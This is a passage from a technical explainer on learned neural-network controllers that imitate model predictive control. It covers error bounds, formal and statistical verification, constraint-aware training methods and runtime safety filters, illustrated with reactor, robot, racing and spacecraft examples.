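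The nearest sample must also lie in the same smooth region as the state, which is harder to check. An MPC's command usually has several such regions. Within each one, the same limits restrict the best plan and the command changes smoothly with the state. At the border between two regions, the command's slope may change abruptly, and in a nonlinear problem the command itself may jump.

For the robot that drives toward a pillar, the expert's command is constant on either side of the center line, so L_E is zero within each region. But a state 1 mm to the left of the line and a sample 1 mm to the right have commands that differ by 1 m/s, and the theorem does not apply to this pair, however dense the samples are. Finite differences can also miss the jump. If engineers pick 10,000 random offsets over a range of 2 m and compare the commands 0.1 mm to either side of each, there is about a 37% chance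 that no pair straddles the line and they estimate L_E as zero.

Denser sampling leaves fewer states whose nearest sample is across a border. But the regions can have any shape, and a thin one may contain no sample. Alsmeier and colleagues therefore leave the final density to the designer's judgment, and for the reactor they used δ without any extra density. They also point out that the borders normally have no volume, so a machine with continuously distributed noise has zero probability of landing exactly on one. However, states right beside a border can still have their nearest sample on the other side.

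A controller that replays stored commands can do without L_E. *Data-driven Acceleration of MPC with Guarantees* (Castellano, Pan and Mallada, 2025) describes one that looks up a recorded command instead of evaluating a network. Suppose the command stored at y takes the system to a state at distance m from the nearest limit. Applying the same command at x changes the next state by at most L_x·‖x − y‖, where L_x is the growth constant of the dynamics, so the next state stays within the limits whenever ‖x − y‖ ≤ m/L_x.

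With a growth constant of 1.11, a sample whose next state is 0.1 from the limits covers a radius of 0.09, while one at 0.01 covers a radius of 0.009. In four dimensions, a radius ten times larger reduces the number of samples needed by a factor of roughly 10,000, so the data can be sparse wherever the expert stays far from the limits. The method assumes that from every permitted state, the expert can bring the system a fixed distance inside its limits in one step. The braking tool cannot do this when it reaches its line at full speed.

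### The price of a smaller error bound

A smaller error bound would make the reactor's expert less cautious, but the samples would have to be closer together. The next table shows what a different bound would cost if the training error were always a fifth of the bound and the Lipschitz constants and safe set did not change:

| Error bound (mol/L) | Range lost by the ninth step | Samples | Time to record |
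|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 42% | 400,000 | 2.3 hours |
| 0.05 | 25% | 6.4 million | 37 hours |
| 0.02 | 14% | 250 million | 60 days |
| 0.01 | 11% | 4 billion | 2.6 years |
| 0.001 | 7% | 40 trillion | 26,000 years |

Halving the bound requires 16 times as many samples, since the reactor has four state variables. Each halving also recovers less range than the one before, because noise alone removes 7% even if the imitation is perfect. A bound of 0.02 might be worth two months of computing, or a few days on a larger machine. A bound of 0.001 would be infeasible, and the existing network would not meet it even on its training samples.

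### Verifying the network directly

A single Lipschitz constant describes the network very crudely. Verification programs work with its actual weights and can prove much smaller bounds.

One method, mixed-integer programming, is an optimization in which some variables must be whole numbers. It suits networks of ReLU neurons, which output z = max(0, a) for an input a. If a is known to lie between −2 and 3, the following constraints describe the neuron exactly:

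z ≥ 0, z ≥ a, z ≤ 3b, z ≤ a + 2(1 − b), with b = 0 or 1

The constraints force z = 0 and a ≤ 0 when b = 0, and z = a when b = 1. The conditions that define a linear MPC's best plan fit the same format, because each limit either restricts the plan or has no effect on it. A solver can then search all states at once for the one with the largest error.

*Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2022) did this for a voltage converter with a network trained on 5,000 samples. The largest error was 0.24, which is large for a command that is normally about 0.34. It occurred at zero current and an output voltage of 6.79, far from the target of 5. The study could prove stability only in a region smaller than the set of states for which the MPC has a solution. *Scaling Mixed-Integer Programming for Certification of Neural Network Controllers Using Bounds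 Tightening* (2024) explains that, for a robust MPC, engineers can compare such a worst-case error directly with ε.

The number of cases makes the proof difficult. Each neuron whose input may have either sign needs its own binary variable b, so 50 undecided neurons allow about 10¹⁵ combinations. Solvers rule out most combinations in large groups, but the time can still grow exponentially with the number of undecided neurons. Tight bounds on each neuron's input help a lot because a neuron whose input is known to be positive needs no b.

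Semidefinite programming avoids the combinations. It replaces each neuron and each MPC constraint with quadratic inequalities that the true values satisfy, which leaves a convex problem. The result is a valid bound but may be larger than the true worst case. The bound in *Bounding the difference between model predictive control and neural networks* (2022) has the form

‖u_network − u_MPC‖² ≤ γ_x‖x‖² + γ for every permitted x

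For example, with γ_x = 0.01 and γ = 0.0004, the error is at most 0.02 at the target and about 0.10 at a distance of 1 from it. The paper also reverses the task and searches for an MPC that stays as close as possible to a given network.

### How large a network can be

Most current verifiers calculate linear upper and lower bounds on each layer's output. If the final bounds are too loose, they split the set of inputs, or treat the two cases of a neuron separately, and recompute the bounds for each part. *E-Globe* (Li, Kazi and colleagues, 2026) tightens upper and lower bounds on the worst case until they nearly meet. On image classifiers, this was substantially faster than mixed-integer programming.

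The annual competition for such tools shows what size of problem they can attempt. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists test problems with networks ranging from a few hundred neurons to 138 million parameters. The problems for the largest network involve changes to a given image, in some cases to a single pixel, whereas a safety controller must be verified over its whole set of states. The competition's problems of this second kind, which test whether a learned safe set is forward invariant, have only two to six state variables.

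Small questions can also take too long. In a trial with 60,000 questions about image classifiers, the tool that later won the competition left 5% of them unfinished after 1,000 seconds each. For one network, it left 14% unfinished.

In one set of problems, networks predict settings for a power grid, and the tools must prove that the worst violation of the grid's limits stays within a tolerance for all electricity demands near a given one. In another set, the tools must prove that the output of an aircraft's taxiing controller stays within a band around a linear formula. Engineers could check a network against an expert in the same way, one region at a time, if the expert's command is linear within each region.

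Rounding limits how small a proven error can be. Many verifiers use exact real arithmetic, but the network runs with rounded numbers. Ladner and colleagues therefore use a separate category for counterexamples that violate an output condition by at most 0.0001. That margin is small for most controllers, but the expert in *Learning the NMPC with Stability Guarantees* tolerates an error of only 0.00026.

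A nonlinear MPC has no simple formula to give to a verifier. Engineers can instead verify the machine and the network together, without the MPC. They start with a box of possible states, bound the network's commands over that box, and calculate a new box that contains every possible next state. If no box touches the unsafe states, the system is safe for as many steps as they calculated. The boxes are larger than the true sets of states, so a box can touch the unsafe states even when the system is safe.

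In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) reduce this excess by tracking how later states depend on earlier ones and splitting boxes that grow too large. They tested their program on 12 standard problems with 2 to 12 state variables and 10 to 50 time steps. A safety or target requirement holds in eight of these problems, and the program proved it in six. For a simulated vehicle with a network of 500 neurons, the program took 79 seconds, while one mixed-integer tool took 66 minutes and another took four and a half hours.

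The two unproven cases were a quadrotor with 12 state variables and a docking spacecraft with only four. The spacecraft starts from a much wider range of positions than most of the other systems, which probably makes its boxes harder to keep small. Cameras also make safety harder to prove. Akinwande and colleagues describe an earlier study of a car that brakes for an obstacle, with a second network in place of the camera. The researchers in that study divided distance and speed into 10,000 cells, and in 38.7% of them they could neither prove safety nor find a crash.

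### Statistical validation

Hertneck and colleagues accepted a weaker guarantee that does not become harder to obtain as the number of state variables grows. They chose random starting states from which the expert controller for their reactor has a valid plan, and let the network control the reactor until it reached the terminal region. At each step they also calculated the expert's command, and a run passed if the network's command never differed from it by more than the tolerated 0.0051.

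Let μ be the unknown probability that a run passes, and μ̂ the share of passes in p independent test runs. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far apart the two can be. Score each run as X = 1 for a pass and X = 0 for a failure. Markov's inequality, applied to an exponential of the total score, gives for any s > 0

P(μ̂ − μ ≥ t) ≤ e^(−spt)·(E[e^(s(X−μ))])^p ≤ e^(−spt + ps²/8)

The last step uses a lemma that holds for any score between 0 and 1. The right-hand side is smallest at s = 4t, where it equals e^(−2pt²). The same argument works in the other direction, so

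P(|μ̂ − μ| ≥ t) ≤ 2e^(−2pt²)

To be 99% confident, engineers set the right-hand side to 0.01 and solve for t:

t = √(ln(200)/(2p))

They can then state with 99% confidence that μ is at least μ̂ − t.

In the reactor test, 99.87% of 34,980 runs passed. Here t is 0.0087, so with 99% confidence, at least 99.0% of random starting states lead to a run that passes. The 99.0% describes the network's performance, while the 99% confidence accounts for the risk that an unusually lucky set of test runs makes the network look better than it is.

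Hoeffding's inequality gives a very conservative bound when nearly all runs pass. About 45 of the 34,980 runs failed, whereas a network with a true pass rate of 99% would fail about 350. For the same data, the exact binomial distribution gives a lower bound of about 99.8% on the pass rate.

*Learning the NMPC with Stability Guarantees* uses the empirical Bernstein inequality, which takes the variance of the scores into account and is tighter when most runs pass. For its own network, it obtained these lower bounds on the pass rate at 99.999% confidence:

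| Test runs | Hoeffding | Empirical Bernstein |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 83.6% | 84.2% |
| 10,000 | 88.5% | 89.3% |
| 100,000 | 90.2% | 90.5% |

The gain is modest because only 91% of the runs passed. The same formula would have given 99.8% for Hertneck and colleagues' reactor test.

The formulas assume that engineers fix the number of runs in advance. Hertneck and colleagues instead add runs and check again whenever the test falls short. With enough checks, a network slightly below the target may pass by luck. Their result is so far above 99% by the exact calculation that this hardly matters, but it could in a closer case. The procedure in *Learning the NMPC with Stability Guarantees* guards against lucky passes by repeating a successful test on new starting states. Trying several networks creates a similar risk. If engineers test ten inadequate networks at 99% confidence, the chance that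 at least one passes can be almost 10%.

### Failed error tests and broken constraints

The reactor result does not guarantee that a run from a given starting state will pass the error test. Up to 1% of starting states may lead to a run that fails, and these may all be clustered, for instance along one edge of the safe set. A coverage proof would rule out such a cluster if its constants are right.

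A run can fail the error test without breaking a constraint. In *Learning the NMPC with Stability Guarantees*, about 9% of the runs failed the test, yet the network broke no constraint in 500,000 other runs. The expert's margins allow for the worst error in the worst direction at every step, and an actual run seldom comes close to that. The test was also stricter than necessary, because it counted an error in any of the five commands the network planned, although the machine carries out only the first.

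Engineers can therefore count broken constraints directly. If 500,000 runs produce no violations, the exact binomial calculation gives 99% confidence that fewer than one run in 108,000 breaks a constraint. *Learning Constrained Adaptive Differentiable Predictive Control Policies with Guarantees* (Drgoňa, Tuor and Vrabie, 2022) applies Hoeffding's inequality in this way to a network that has no expert to imitate. Direct counting is also faster because it doesn't require solving the expert's optimization at every step.

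However, counting violations only checks safety during the simulated run, under the disturbances that occurred in it. A run that passes the error test satisfies the assumptions of the safety theorem, so it is safe under any disturbance the expert's design allows for, as long as the error also stays within the bound in the states that disturbance leads to. In the reactor test, the system also stays safe after the run ends, because the backup controller takes over.

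The number of independent runs matters more than the number of steps. Alsmeier and colleagues' 16,000 steps came from 100 runs, some of which started at deliberately chosen extreme points. The runs with random starting points can, on their own, rule out only a failure probability above about 5% per run. They are a useful check on the coverage theorem but would be weak evidence without it.

### Failure probabilities of one in a million

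Suppose that a network must fail in at most one run in a million. If its true failure probability is q, the chance that n runs all succeed is (1 − q)^n. For 99% confidence, this chance must be at most 1% when q is one in a million:

n = ln(0.01)/ln(1 − 0.000001) ≈ 4.6 million

With Hoeffding's inequality, t must be one in a million, which requires ln(200)/(2t²), or about 2.6 trillion runs. The difference is smaller for less demanding targets:

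| Permitted failure probability | Runs without failure, exact | Runs without failure, Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 459 | 26,500 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4,603 | 2.6 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 46,050 | 265 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 4.6 million | 2.6 trillion |

A single failure in the test raises the exact requirement for one in a million from 4.6 to 6.6 million runs.

Whether 4.6 million runs are feasible depends on how long each run takes. If a run has 100 steps and the expert needs 0.71 seconds for each, as in the reactor of Hertneck and colleagues, the error test takes about ten years on one computer. Running only the network, at 3 ms per step, takes 16 days. Tests on a physical machine are much slower. A single robot would have to run for 525 years without a dangerous failure of its safety function to show that such failures occur at most once in a million hours, the upper limit for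 performance level d.

### Differences between test and use

These probabilities apply only to starting states drawn the same way as in the test. Hertneck and colleagues drew theirs uniformly from the set of states with a valid plan, but a real reactor usually starts in much the same way each time. If every starting state is at most K times as likely in use as in the test, the failure probability is at most K times as high. For example, if operators always start the reactor in a region that makes up 2% of the tested set, with all states in it equally likely, K is 50. A proven failure probability of 1% in the test then allows up to 50% in use. If the region makes up 1% or less of the set, the bound is at least 100%, so the test gives no guarantee.

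Engineers can avoid this by drawing the test states from records of actual operation, if they have such records and the operation does not change. They can also test each important region separately, which multiplies the number of runs.

Choosing realistic starting states does not correct an inaccurate simulator. If the real brakes are 10% weaker than the simulated ones, every test run has the wrong dynamics, however many runs there are. The coverage theorem has a similar weakness, because it bounds only the difference between the network and the expert, and the expert uses the same model of the brakes. In both cases engineers have to reserve part of the tolerated disturbance for the model's error, as Nubert and colleagues did for their robot arm.

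## Training a controller to break its constraints less often

Engineers can use a proof or a test to reject a network, but not to repair it. If a controller breaks its limits too often, they can change how they train it. They usually start with the loss, because the ordinary imitation loss contains no information about the limits.

The speed-controlled tool overshoots its fixture by 0.5 mm if the network is always 1 mm/s too fast, and stops 0.5 mm short if the network is always 1 mm/s too slow. Both networks have a squared error of 1 in every state, so their losses are equal. An error of 1 mm/s also counts as much at a distance of 100 mm, where it hardly matters, as it does at contact. *A Simple Approach to Constraint-Aware Imitation Learning with Application to Autonomous Racing* (Cao, Joa and Borrelli, 2025) criticizes this loss for ignoring constraints and for lacking penalties that depend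 on an error's direction.

### Putting the constraints into the loss

An MPC expert already contains a cost and constraints, which give a better measure of an error. *Imitation Learning from Nonlinear MPC via the Exact Q-Loss* (Ghezzi, Hoffman and colleagues, 2023) builds its loss from the expert's Q-function, which is the cost of the best plan that begins with the network's command. In the paper's test, networks trained this way broke constraints significantly less often than networks trained with behavior cloning, at a similar or lower operating cost. The exact loss requires solving an optimization problem for every new sample, so the paper also derives an approximation that needs less computation. *Statistically Consistent Approximate Model Predictive Control* instead adds the cost of the current step to a learned estimate of the expert's remaining cost from the next state.

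*Stability-Aware Imitation Learning from Model Predictive Control for Autonomous Vehicle Lateral Control* (2026) shows how such a loss weighs a small steering error δ. Near the expert's command, the error adds a cost of about ½δᵀHδ, where H measures how sharply the cost rises. If H is 100 in a fast bend and 1 on a straight, the same error adds 100 times as much cost in the bend. However, this formula assumes that the expert's command is not at a limit, and it gives δ and −δ the same cost, so it can't show which direction of error is more dangerous.

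A violation penalty does depend on direction. Cao, Joa and Borrelli minimize

‖u_network − u_expert‖² − λ log p(next state)

where p is a second network's estimate of the probability that a state is safe, and λ is the penalty weight. With λ = 10, the penalty is 0.1 at p = 0.99, 6.9 at p = 0.5 and 46 at p = 0.01. To train p, they label every state from a successful run as safe. States from failed runs count as unsafe unless they lie among nearby safe ones, since a run that ends in a crash may have been safe for most of its length. A third network predicts the next state, so the method needs no model of the car.

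They tested the method on a simulated race car, counting laps until the first violation, up to 50. With a camera and speed measurements as input, their network completed 50 laps within about 80 rounds of training, while plain imitation never got past 10 laps. The successful network averaged 5.67 seconds per lap, against 4.81 for the expert. Every test began from the same starting condition, and training stopped when the network had completed 50 laps for the second time. Because the same test decided when to stop training and measured success, the result looks better than it would on new starting conditions. *PILOT* (2026) also combines an imitation loss with a constraint penalty, but for drones.

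As in the earlier gripper example, a quadratic penalty can leave a permanent violation even when training succeeds. Raising the penalty's weight shrinks the violation but also requires smaller training steps. Cao and Borrelli (2026), in *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning*, prove that for any finite weight, this kind of penalty misses the best safe solution whenever moving from that solution toward unsafe commands would lower the imitation loss.

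### Alternating imitation and safety steps

Cao and Borrelli separate the two goals. For each training state, they use a safety filter to find the projection of the network's command, meaning the nearest safe command. Their training program then repeats the following steps:

1. Take one gradient step that moves the network's commands toward the recorded demonstrations.
2. Compute the projection of the network's current command in each training state.
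3. Take a gradient step that moves the commands toward these projections.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a total of K times, where K grows slowly as training continues.

Suppose the gripper presses with 60 N in the demonstrations, and the controller currently commands the 50 N limit. An imitation step that covers a tenth of the distance to 60 N raises the command to 51 N. If each safety step halves the excess, eight of them reduce it from 1 N to about 0.004 N. A real network can't adjust one command this independently, because its weights affect the commands in all states.

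The convergence theorem therefore makes assumptions about how the weights move the commands:

- **Projections:** the training states are fixed, and each has a convex set of safe commands onto which the program can project exactly.
- **Imitation steps:** each one moves the commands toward the demonstrations with a relative error of at most κ, apart from an error that vanishes over time.
- **Safety steps:** each one moves the commands at least a fraction b of the way toward their projections, with a relative error of at most κ_S, which is below 1.
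- **Number of steps:** K grows without limit, and the commands never start a block of safety steps more than some fixed distance from the safe sets.

Each safety step then multiplies the typical distance from the safe commands by at most 1 − b(1 − κ_S). With b = 0.5 and κ_S = 0.2 this factor is 0.6, so eight steps leave less than 2% of the distance. Violations on the training states therefore tend to zero. If κ + κ_S is also below 1, the commands end up within

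(κ + κ_S)/(1 − κ − κ_S) · d

of the best safe imitation, where d is the distance between the demonstrations and the safe commands. The theorem doesn't cover any state outside the training set.

Recomputing the projections matters because a network may be unable to output a particular set of projected commands exactly. If the targets stay fixed, training can stall with commands still outside the safe set. With recomputed targets, the network only needs to be able to keep moving its commands toward the safe set.

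An earlier method by Cao and Borrelli (2025) projects changes to the controller's weights instead of projecting its commands. It starts from a safe controller and accepts only changes that keep a chosen set of simulated runs safe. Its safety guarantee also depends on which runs the engineers include.

### The racing experiment

The 2026 study used a simulated car on an L-shaped track. The expert was fast but violated constraints in 31 of 120 episodes. With a safety filter on its commands, it had no violations and lapped in 5.219 seconds instead of 5.171. Cao and Borrelli wanted a network that matched the lap time of plain imitation without needing the filter while driving.

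Training ran for 300 rounds of DAgger, so the network's own driving determined many of the training states. The filter that supplied the safe commands compared 57 candidates near the network's command. It accepted a candidate only if the car could then steer to the center line while braking and stay on a slightly narrowed track for 15 predicted steps. The number of safety steps rose from one to eight during training.

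The final networks drove without a filter for up to 12 laps per episode. An episode counted as a violation if the car went more than 0.55 m from the center line or turned more than 90° away from the track's direction:

| Training method | Violating episodes | Share | Lap time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 55 of 360 | 15.3% | 5.144 |
| Imitation of the filtered expert | 24 of 360 | 6.7% | 5.189 |
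| Penalty, best weight (0.1) | 21 of 360 | 5.8% | 5.136 |
| Penalty, weight 10 | 149 of 720 | 20.7% | 5.209 |
| Alternating steps, fixed projections | 44 of 720 | 6.1% | 5.142 |
| Alternating steps, new projections | 7 of 720 | 1.0% | 5.139 |

Safe demonstrations alone did not produce a safe network. A network trained to imitate the filtered expert still had violations in 6.7% of episodes. The alternating method had about one-sixth as many violations as the best penalty, and its laps were no slower. The penalty did worse partly because it made fewer safety updates, but with the same number of updates and a penalty weight of 10, it still had violations in 41 of 720 episodes.

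The alternating method also has a safety weight that sets the size of its safety steps. With weights of 1 or less, violations occurred in 137 of 1,080 episodes, about as many as with plain imitation. With weights of 10 or 100, they occurred in 13 of 1,080. Designers therefore need to make this weight large enough, whereas raising the weight on a penalty can make results worse. Taking a constant seven safety steps worked nearly as well as increasing the number, with violations in 9 of 360 episodes.

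### Why the theorem does not explain the racing result

In a simpler test, Cao and Borrelli trained a network to plan 20 commands for a moving point. The demonstrations broke a limit in about 70% of the training states, so nearly every safety step was useful. The alternating method cut the share of test runs with violations from 58% to between 0 and 1%, which broadly matches the theory.

In the race, the filter changed the network's command in 6 to 7.5% of the states used for safety steps. In each block, 88 to 95% of the squared change in commands fell on states that needed no correction, so κ_S was about 0.94 or higher. This means the actual change was at least 70° from the intended direction. The condition κ + κ_S < 1 fails, and the filter's set of safe commands isn't convex either.

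Cao and Borrelli traced the improvement to the data. They trained new networks by plain imitation on the final training set from a run with safety steps. These networks violated constraints in 13 of 360 episodes, compared with 110 of 360 for networks trained the same way on data from a plain imitation run. The safety steps had changed how the car drove during training, so DAgger collected the expert's actions in different states, and those actions were safer to imitate.

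The benefit will probably be smaller when engineers have only a fixed recording, such as one of a human operator. Cao and Borrelli did not repeat the data test with the penalty method, so it is unclear how much of the difference between the two methods comes from the data. They still recommend a safety filter at run time as a fallback.

### A low violation rate without a bound

The racing study reports violations in 1% of episodes but doesn't report their depth, so the deepest violation could still be larger than the margin.

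An older robot experiment shows how weak the connection between rate and depth can be. Kiemel and Kröger (2021), in *Learning Robot Trajectories subject to Kinematic Joint Constraints*, used reinforcement learning to make a simulated seven-joint arm move as fast as possible. Their hard penalty set the reward to zero whenever a joint exceeded a limit. Their soft penalty began to reduce the reward at half the limit. They ran each trained network 1,000 times:

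| Penalty | Commands per second | Runs with a violation | Greatest position / limit | Greatest speed / limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft | 240 | 8.0% | 1.25 | 0.90 |
| Soft | 20 | 1.2% | 0.93 | 1.14 |
| Hard | 240 | 52.7% | 1.43 | 1.56 |
| Hard | 20 | 41.5% | 1.14 | 1.69 |

Violations can be rare without being small. With the soft penalty at 20 commands per second, nearly 99% of runs stayed within the limits, but the fastest joint exceeded its speed limit by 14%. The task rewarded motion near the limits, so penalties may do better on easier tasks.

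The rate of 1% is also an average over six trained networks. Four had no violations in 120 episodes, one had two and one had five. Someone who trains a single network could therefore get one with a rate of about 4%. Zero violations in 120 episodes is still compatible, at 99% confidence, with a true rate of up to 3.8%. An episode of 12 laps takes about a minute, so a rate of 1% per episode means a roughly 43% chance of at least one violation per hour if episodes are independent.

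The measured rates are good evidence that one training method beats another on the same simulated task. A better network may also need fewer corrections from a filter at run time. But if a single violation can do serious damage, a 1% violation rate with no limit on how far the machine can exceed the constraint is not enough to justify running the network without a filter.

### Bounding the violation during training

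Vlantis, Bridgeman and Zavlanos (2023), in *Failing with Grace*, train a network while calculating where it could break its constraints. Their robot is a flat shape that moves and turns among walls. They first train the network on collision-free paths, then improve it as follows:

1. Divide the robot's possible positions and angles into boxes, with smaller boxes near the walls.
2. For each box, bound all commands that the network could send from inside it.
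3. Calculate a larger box that contains every possible next state.
4. Penalize the part of this larger box that lies outside the known safe boxes, and update the network.
5. Split boxes whose next states might be unsafe, merge others where possible, and repeat.

The calculation is a form of reachability analysis like the one that verifies finished networks. Here its result enters the loss:

total loss = imitation loss + λ Σ V²

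where V measures how much of each next-state box lies outside the safe set. The penalty covers whole regions, including states for which there are no demonstrations.

The bound differs from box to box, so engineers can see where violations are possible and how large they can be. The published algorithm applies one tolerance everywhere, but it checks each box separately, so designers could adapt it to allow more overlap at a padded wall than at a glass door.

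The tolerance limits the area of the robot's outline that may extend past a wall, but not how far it extends. An area of 0.01 m² could be a corner that reaches 10 cm into the wall or a strip 1 m long and 1 cm deep. The algorithm discards any box that still exceeds the tolerance at the smallest permitted size, so the guarantee doesn't cover robots that start in those boxes. The guarantee covers only one time step, and Vlantis and colleagues leave limits on violations over several steps to future work.

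The simulation used a rectangular robot in two rooms joined by a corridor. Vlantis, Bridgeman and Zavlanos (2021) give the numbers in a longer version of the paper. Over 50 rounds, the calculated volume of next states outside the safe set fell by different amounts for three networks:

| Hidden layers | Smallest box width | Reduction in unsafe volume | Increase in training loss |
|---|---|---|---|
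| 3 | 0.10 m | 84.6% | 7% |
| 3 | 0.25 m | 54.4% | 6% |
| 2 | 0.10 m | 30.9% | 7% |

None of the volumes reached zero, so the method did not prove that the safe set is forward invariant for any of the networks. The volumes are upper bounds, so some of the reduction may come from tighter bounds instead of safer behavior. The simulated robot also had no momentum, while a real one can keep moving toward a wall after the network commands a turn away from it.

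### Networks that satisfy a constraint by design

Kiemel and Kröger avoided the penalties' violations by changing what the network's output means. Before each command, their program calculates the range of accelerations from which a joint can still respect all its later limits. The network outputs a number m between −1 and 1, and the program converts it to

a = a_min + (1 + m)/2 · (a_max − a_min)

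If the range is −4 to 2 rad/s², an output of 0.5 becomes an acceleration of 0.5 rad/s². Even a badly trained network can't produce an acceleration outside the range. In 1,000 runs at each command rate, no joint exceeded its position or speed limit. At 240 commands per second, the joints moved 28% faster on average than with the hard penalty. The method treats each joint separately, so it does not prevent collisions or excessive torque.

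Other designs end the network with a layer that moves its output into a set of safe commands. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a projection layer that still lets training adjust the earlier layers. This layer can be slow, and unlike Cao and Borrelli's projections, it remains part of the controller at run time. In *Enforcing Ellipsoidal Constraints in Neural Networks with a Polynomial Safety Layer* (2026), Findeisen, Hirt and colleagues replace the exact projection with a fixed number of simpler steps. Every intermediate result is safe, so stopping early affects only how close the command is to the exact projection. They use the layer to train a drone controller to imitate an MPC expert.

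More complicated constraints make such layers harder to build. The design in *Learning Safe-by-Design Neural Network Controllers* (2026) may have to consider up to 2ⁿ − 1 combinations of n constraints, or 1,023 for ten. *ShardNet* (2026) handles safe sets made of separate pieces, such as the commands that pass an obstacle on either side. It solves an optimization problem for each command and may return nothing when no safe command exists.

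POLICEd RL, Bouvier and colleagues' method, needs no such layer at run time. It places a buffer zone in front of the limit and trains the network to push the system back everywhere in that zone. Inside the buffer, the network's command must be an affine function of the state (a linear function plus a constant). The training program enforces this by adjusting the network's biases.

This structure reduces the safety check to the buffer's corners. Write the constraint as Cs ≤ d, where s is the state, and suppose that an affine model predicts the rate of change of Cs to within ε. If the real rate is at most −2ε at every corner, the proof takes three steps:

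1. At the corners, the model's rate is at most −2ε + ε = −ε.
2. With an affine command, the model's rate is affine too, so it can't be higher inside the buffer than at the highest corner. It is at most −ε everywhere.
3. The real rate differs from the model's by at most ε, so it is never positive.

The system therefore can't cross the buffer. For the speed-controlled tool with ε = 0.5 mm/s, the network must make the tool back away at 1 mm/s or more at both ends of the buffer. If the real ε is 2 mm/s, a network that passes the same check could still let the tool approach at up to 3 mm/s somewhere between the two ends. Engineers estimate ε from samples, as they do Lipschitz constants, and the samples can miss the worst error.

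The theorem also requires the command to directly affect the constrained quantity's rate of change, as a barrier function does, so it does not cover a limit on the braking tool's gap. It assumes a single affine constraint and motion without randomness. When the controller acts in discrete time steps, the buffer must be wider than the largest possible step toward the limit. A tool that can move at 200 mm/s and receives a command every 10 ms can move 2 mm per step, so its buffer must be wider than 2 mm.

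Bouvier and colleagues tested the method on a simulated seven-joint arm that had to reach a target without crossing a forbidden surface. Over 500 runs per method, they found:

| Training method | Runs without a violation | Target reached without a violation |
|---|---|---|
| POLICEd RL | 100% | 93.4% |
| Learned barrier function | 86.2% | 86.2% |
| Limit on average cost | 89.9% | 2.0% |
| Ordinary network with penalty | 28.4% | 12.0% |
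| Ordinary network without penalty | 53.4% | 48.8% |
| POLICEd RL without penalty | 41.6% | 41.6% |

The controller trained with a limit on average cost had few violations but almost never completed the task. The penalty made the ordinary network perform worse, but POLICEd RL needed it. The affine structure makes safety easy to check, but the theorem does not guarantee that training will find commands that push the arm back. Checking the corners also becomes impractical for systems with many state variables. A box-shaped buffer has 1,024 corners with the arm's ten state variables and more than a billion with thirty.

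## Correcting the learned controller while it runs

Better training makes violations rarer, but for most networks it can't rule them out. Engineers can still use an imperfect network if a safety filter checks every command before it reaches the motors. Suppose the robot tool is moving at 0.4 m/s, 60 mm from its line, where the barrier condition permits no command above −1.5 m/s². The filter changes a good network's command of −1.4 m/s² and a bad network's command of +2.0 m/s² to the same −1.5 m/s². It leaves a command of −1.9 m/s² unchanged, because the extra braking only delays the tool's arrival.

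The network's error can still waste time or reduce accuracy, but safety now depends on the filter, so nobody has to prove a bound on that error. The filter needs an accurate model of the brakes and fresh measurements, and it has to finish before the next command is due. A safe command also has to exist.

### A one-step filter for a docking spacecraft

In *Safety-Guaranteed Imitation Learning from Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, Meinert, Baldauf and colleagues (2026) put a one-step CBF filter after a network that steers a simulated spacecraft. The spacecraft flies around a target without entering a sphere of 10 m radius. It then approaches from a holding point 15 m away to a distance of 2.3 m, staying inside a cone with a half-angle of 3°. The thrusters deliver at most 0.082 m/s² along each axis, and the controller sends ten commands per second.

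As with the tool's gap, a barrier that contains only the position gives a one-step filter nothing to adjust. The spacecraft's barrier therefore includes the speed:

H = h + |ḣ|ḣ/(2u_max)

Here h is the position constraint, ḣ is its rate of change, and u_max is the strongest available braking. When the spacecraft moves toward the boundary, ḣ is negative and the formula subtracts the stopping distance, just as s − v²/(2a) does for the tool. At each time step:

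1. The network reads the relative position and velocity and proposes an acceleration.
2. The filter looks for the nearest acceleration that the thrusters can deliver and that satisfies the CBF condition for H.
3. In the same optimization, a further condition pulls the spacecraft toward its next stopping point. This condition has a slack variable and the safety condition does not, so safety wins if they conflict.
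4. The thrusters apply the result until the next step.

Meinert and colleagues also built the barrier into the MPC expert and added a penalty for barrier violations to the network's training loss. Over 50 simulated runs, the filter made smaller changes to the commands of networks trained with this penalty than to those of networks trained without it.

One experiment compared several controllers from the same starting state. The controller trained by plain imitation, run without a filter, left the cone and did not settle at the stopping points. The filtered network stayed within its limits and took a slightly longer path than the expert. The same filter also kept a simple linear controller safe, even though that controller had no information about the sphere or the cone. The linear controller still performed poorly, skimming along the boundary with rapidly switching commands.

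The guarantee depends on the barrier, which may be wrong for the cone. The formula for H gives the right stopping distance if h is a distance, but for the cone, h is a difference of two cosines. If u_max is the thrusters' limit of 0.082 m/s², as the notation suggests, the formula leaves far too little room to stop. A spacecraft 10 m from the target that drifts toward the edge of the cone at 0.1 m/s needs 61 mm, and the formula leaves about 0.3 mm. The simulated spacecraft stayed in the cone anyway, but a proof would need a u_max that limits the second derivative of h.

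### A predictive filter with a backup trajectory

A predictive filter does not need a formula for the whole safe set. It accepts a command if it can find a safe way to continue afterward. The version that Wabersich and Zeilinger start from works like this:

1. Read the current state and the network's proposed command.
2. Search for a plan of N commands that respects every limit and ends in a terminal region, as in MPC.
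3. Among all such plans, choose the one whose first command is closest to the proposal.
4. Send that first command, and repeat at the next step.

The rest of the plan is a backup trajectory. As with the MPC expert, extending it by one command from the backup controller gives a valid plan for the next step, so the filter always has a valid plan if its model is exact.

Such a filter can intervene much later than the CBF filter. In the example at 60 mm, suppose the network proposes to accelerate at 0.5 m/s² and the filter runs every 10 ms. After one step, the tool would move at 0.405 m/s with 56 mm left, and full braking would stop it in 41 mm. The predictive filter therefore passes the command, whereas the CBF filter would have replaced it with braking at 1.5 m/s². The predictive filter would keep passing the command until the gap had shrunk to about 45 mm. The plan must cover the whole stop,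 which here takes about 22 steps.

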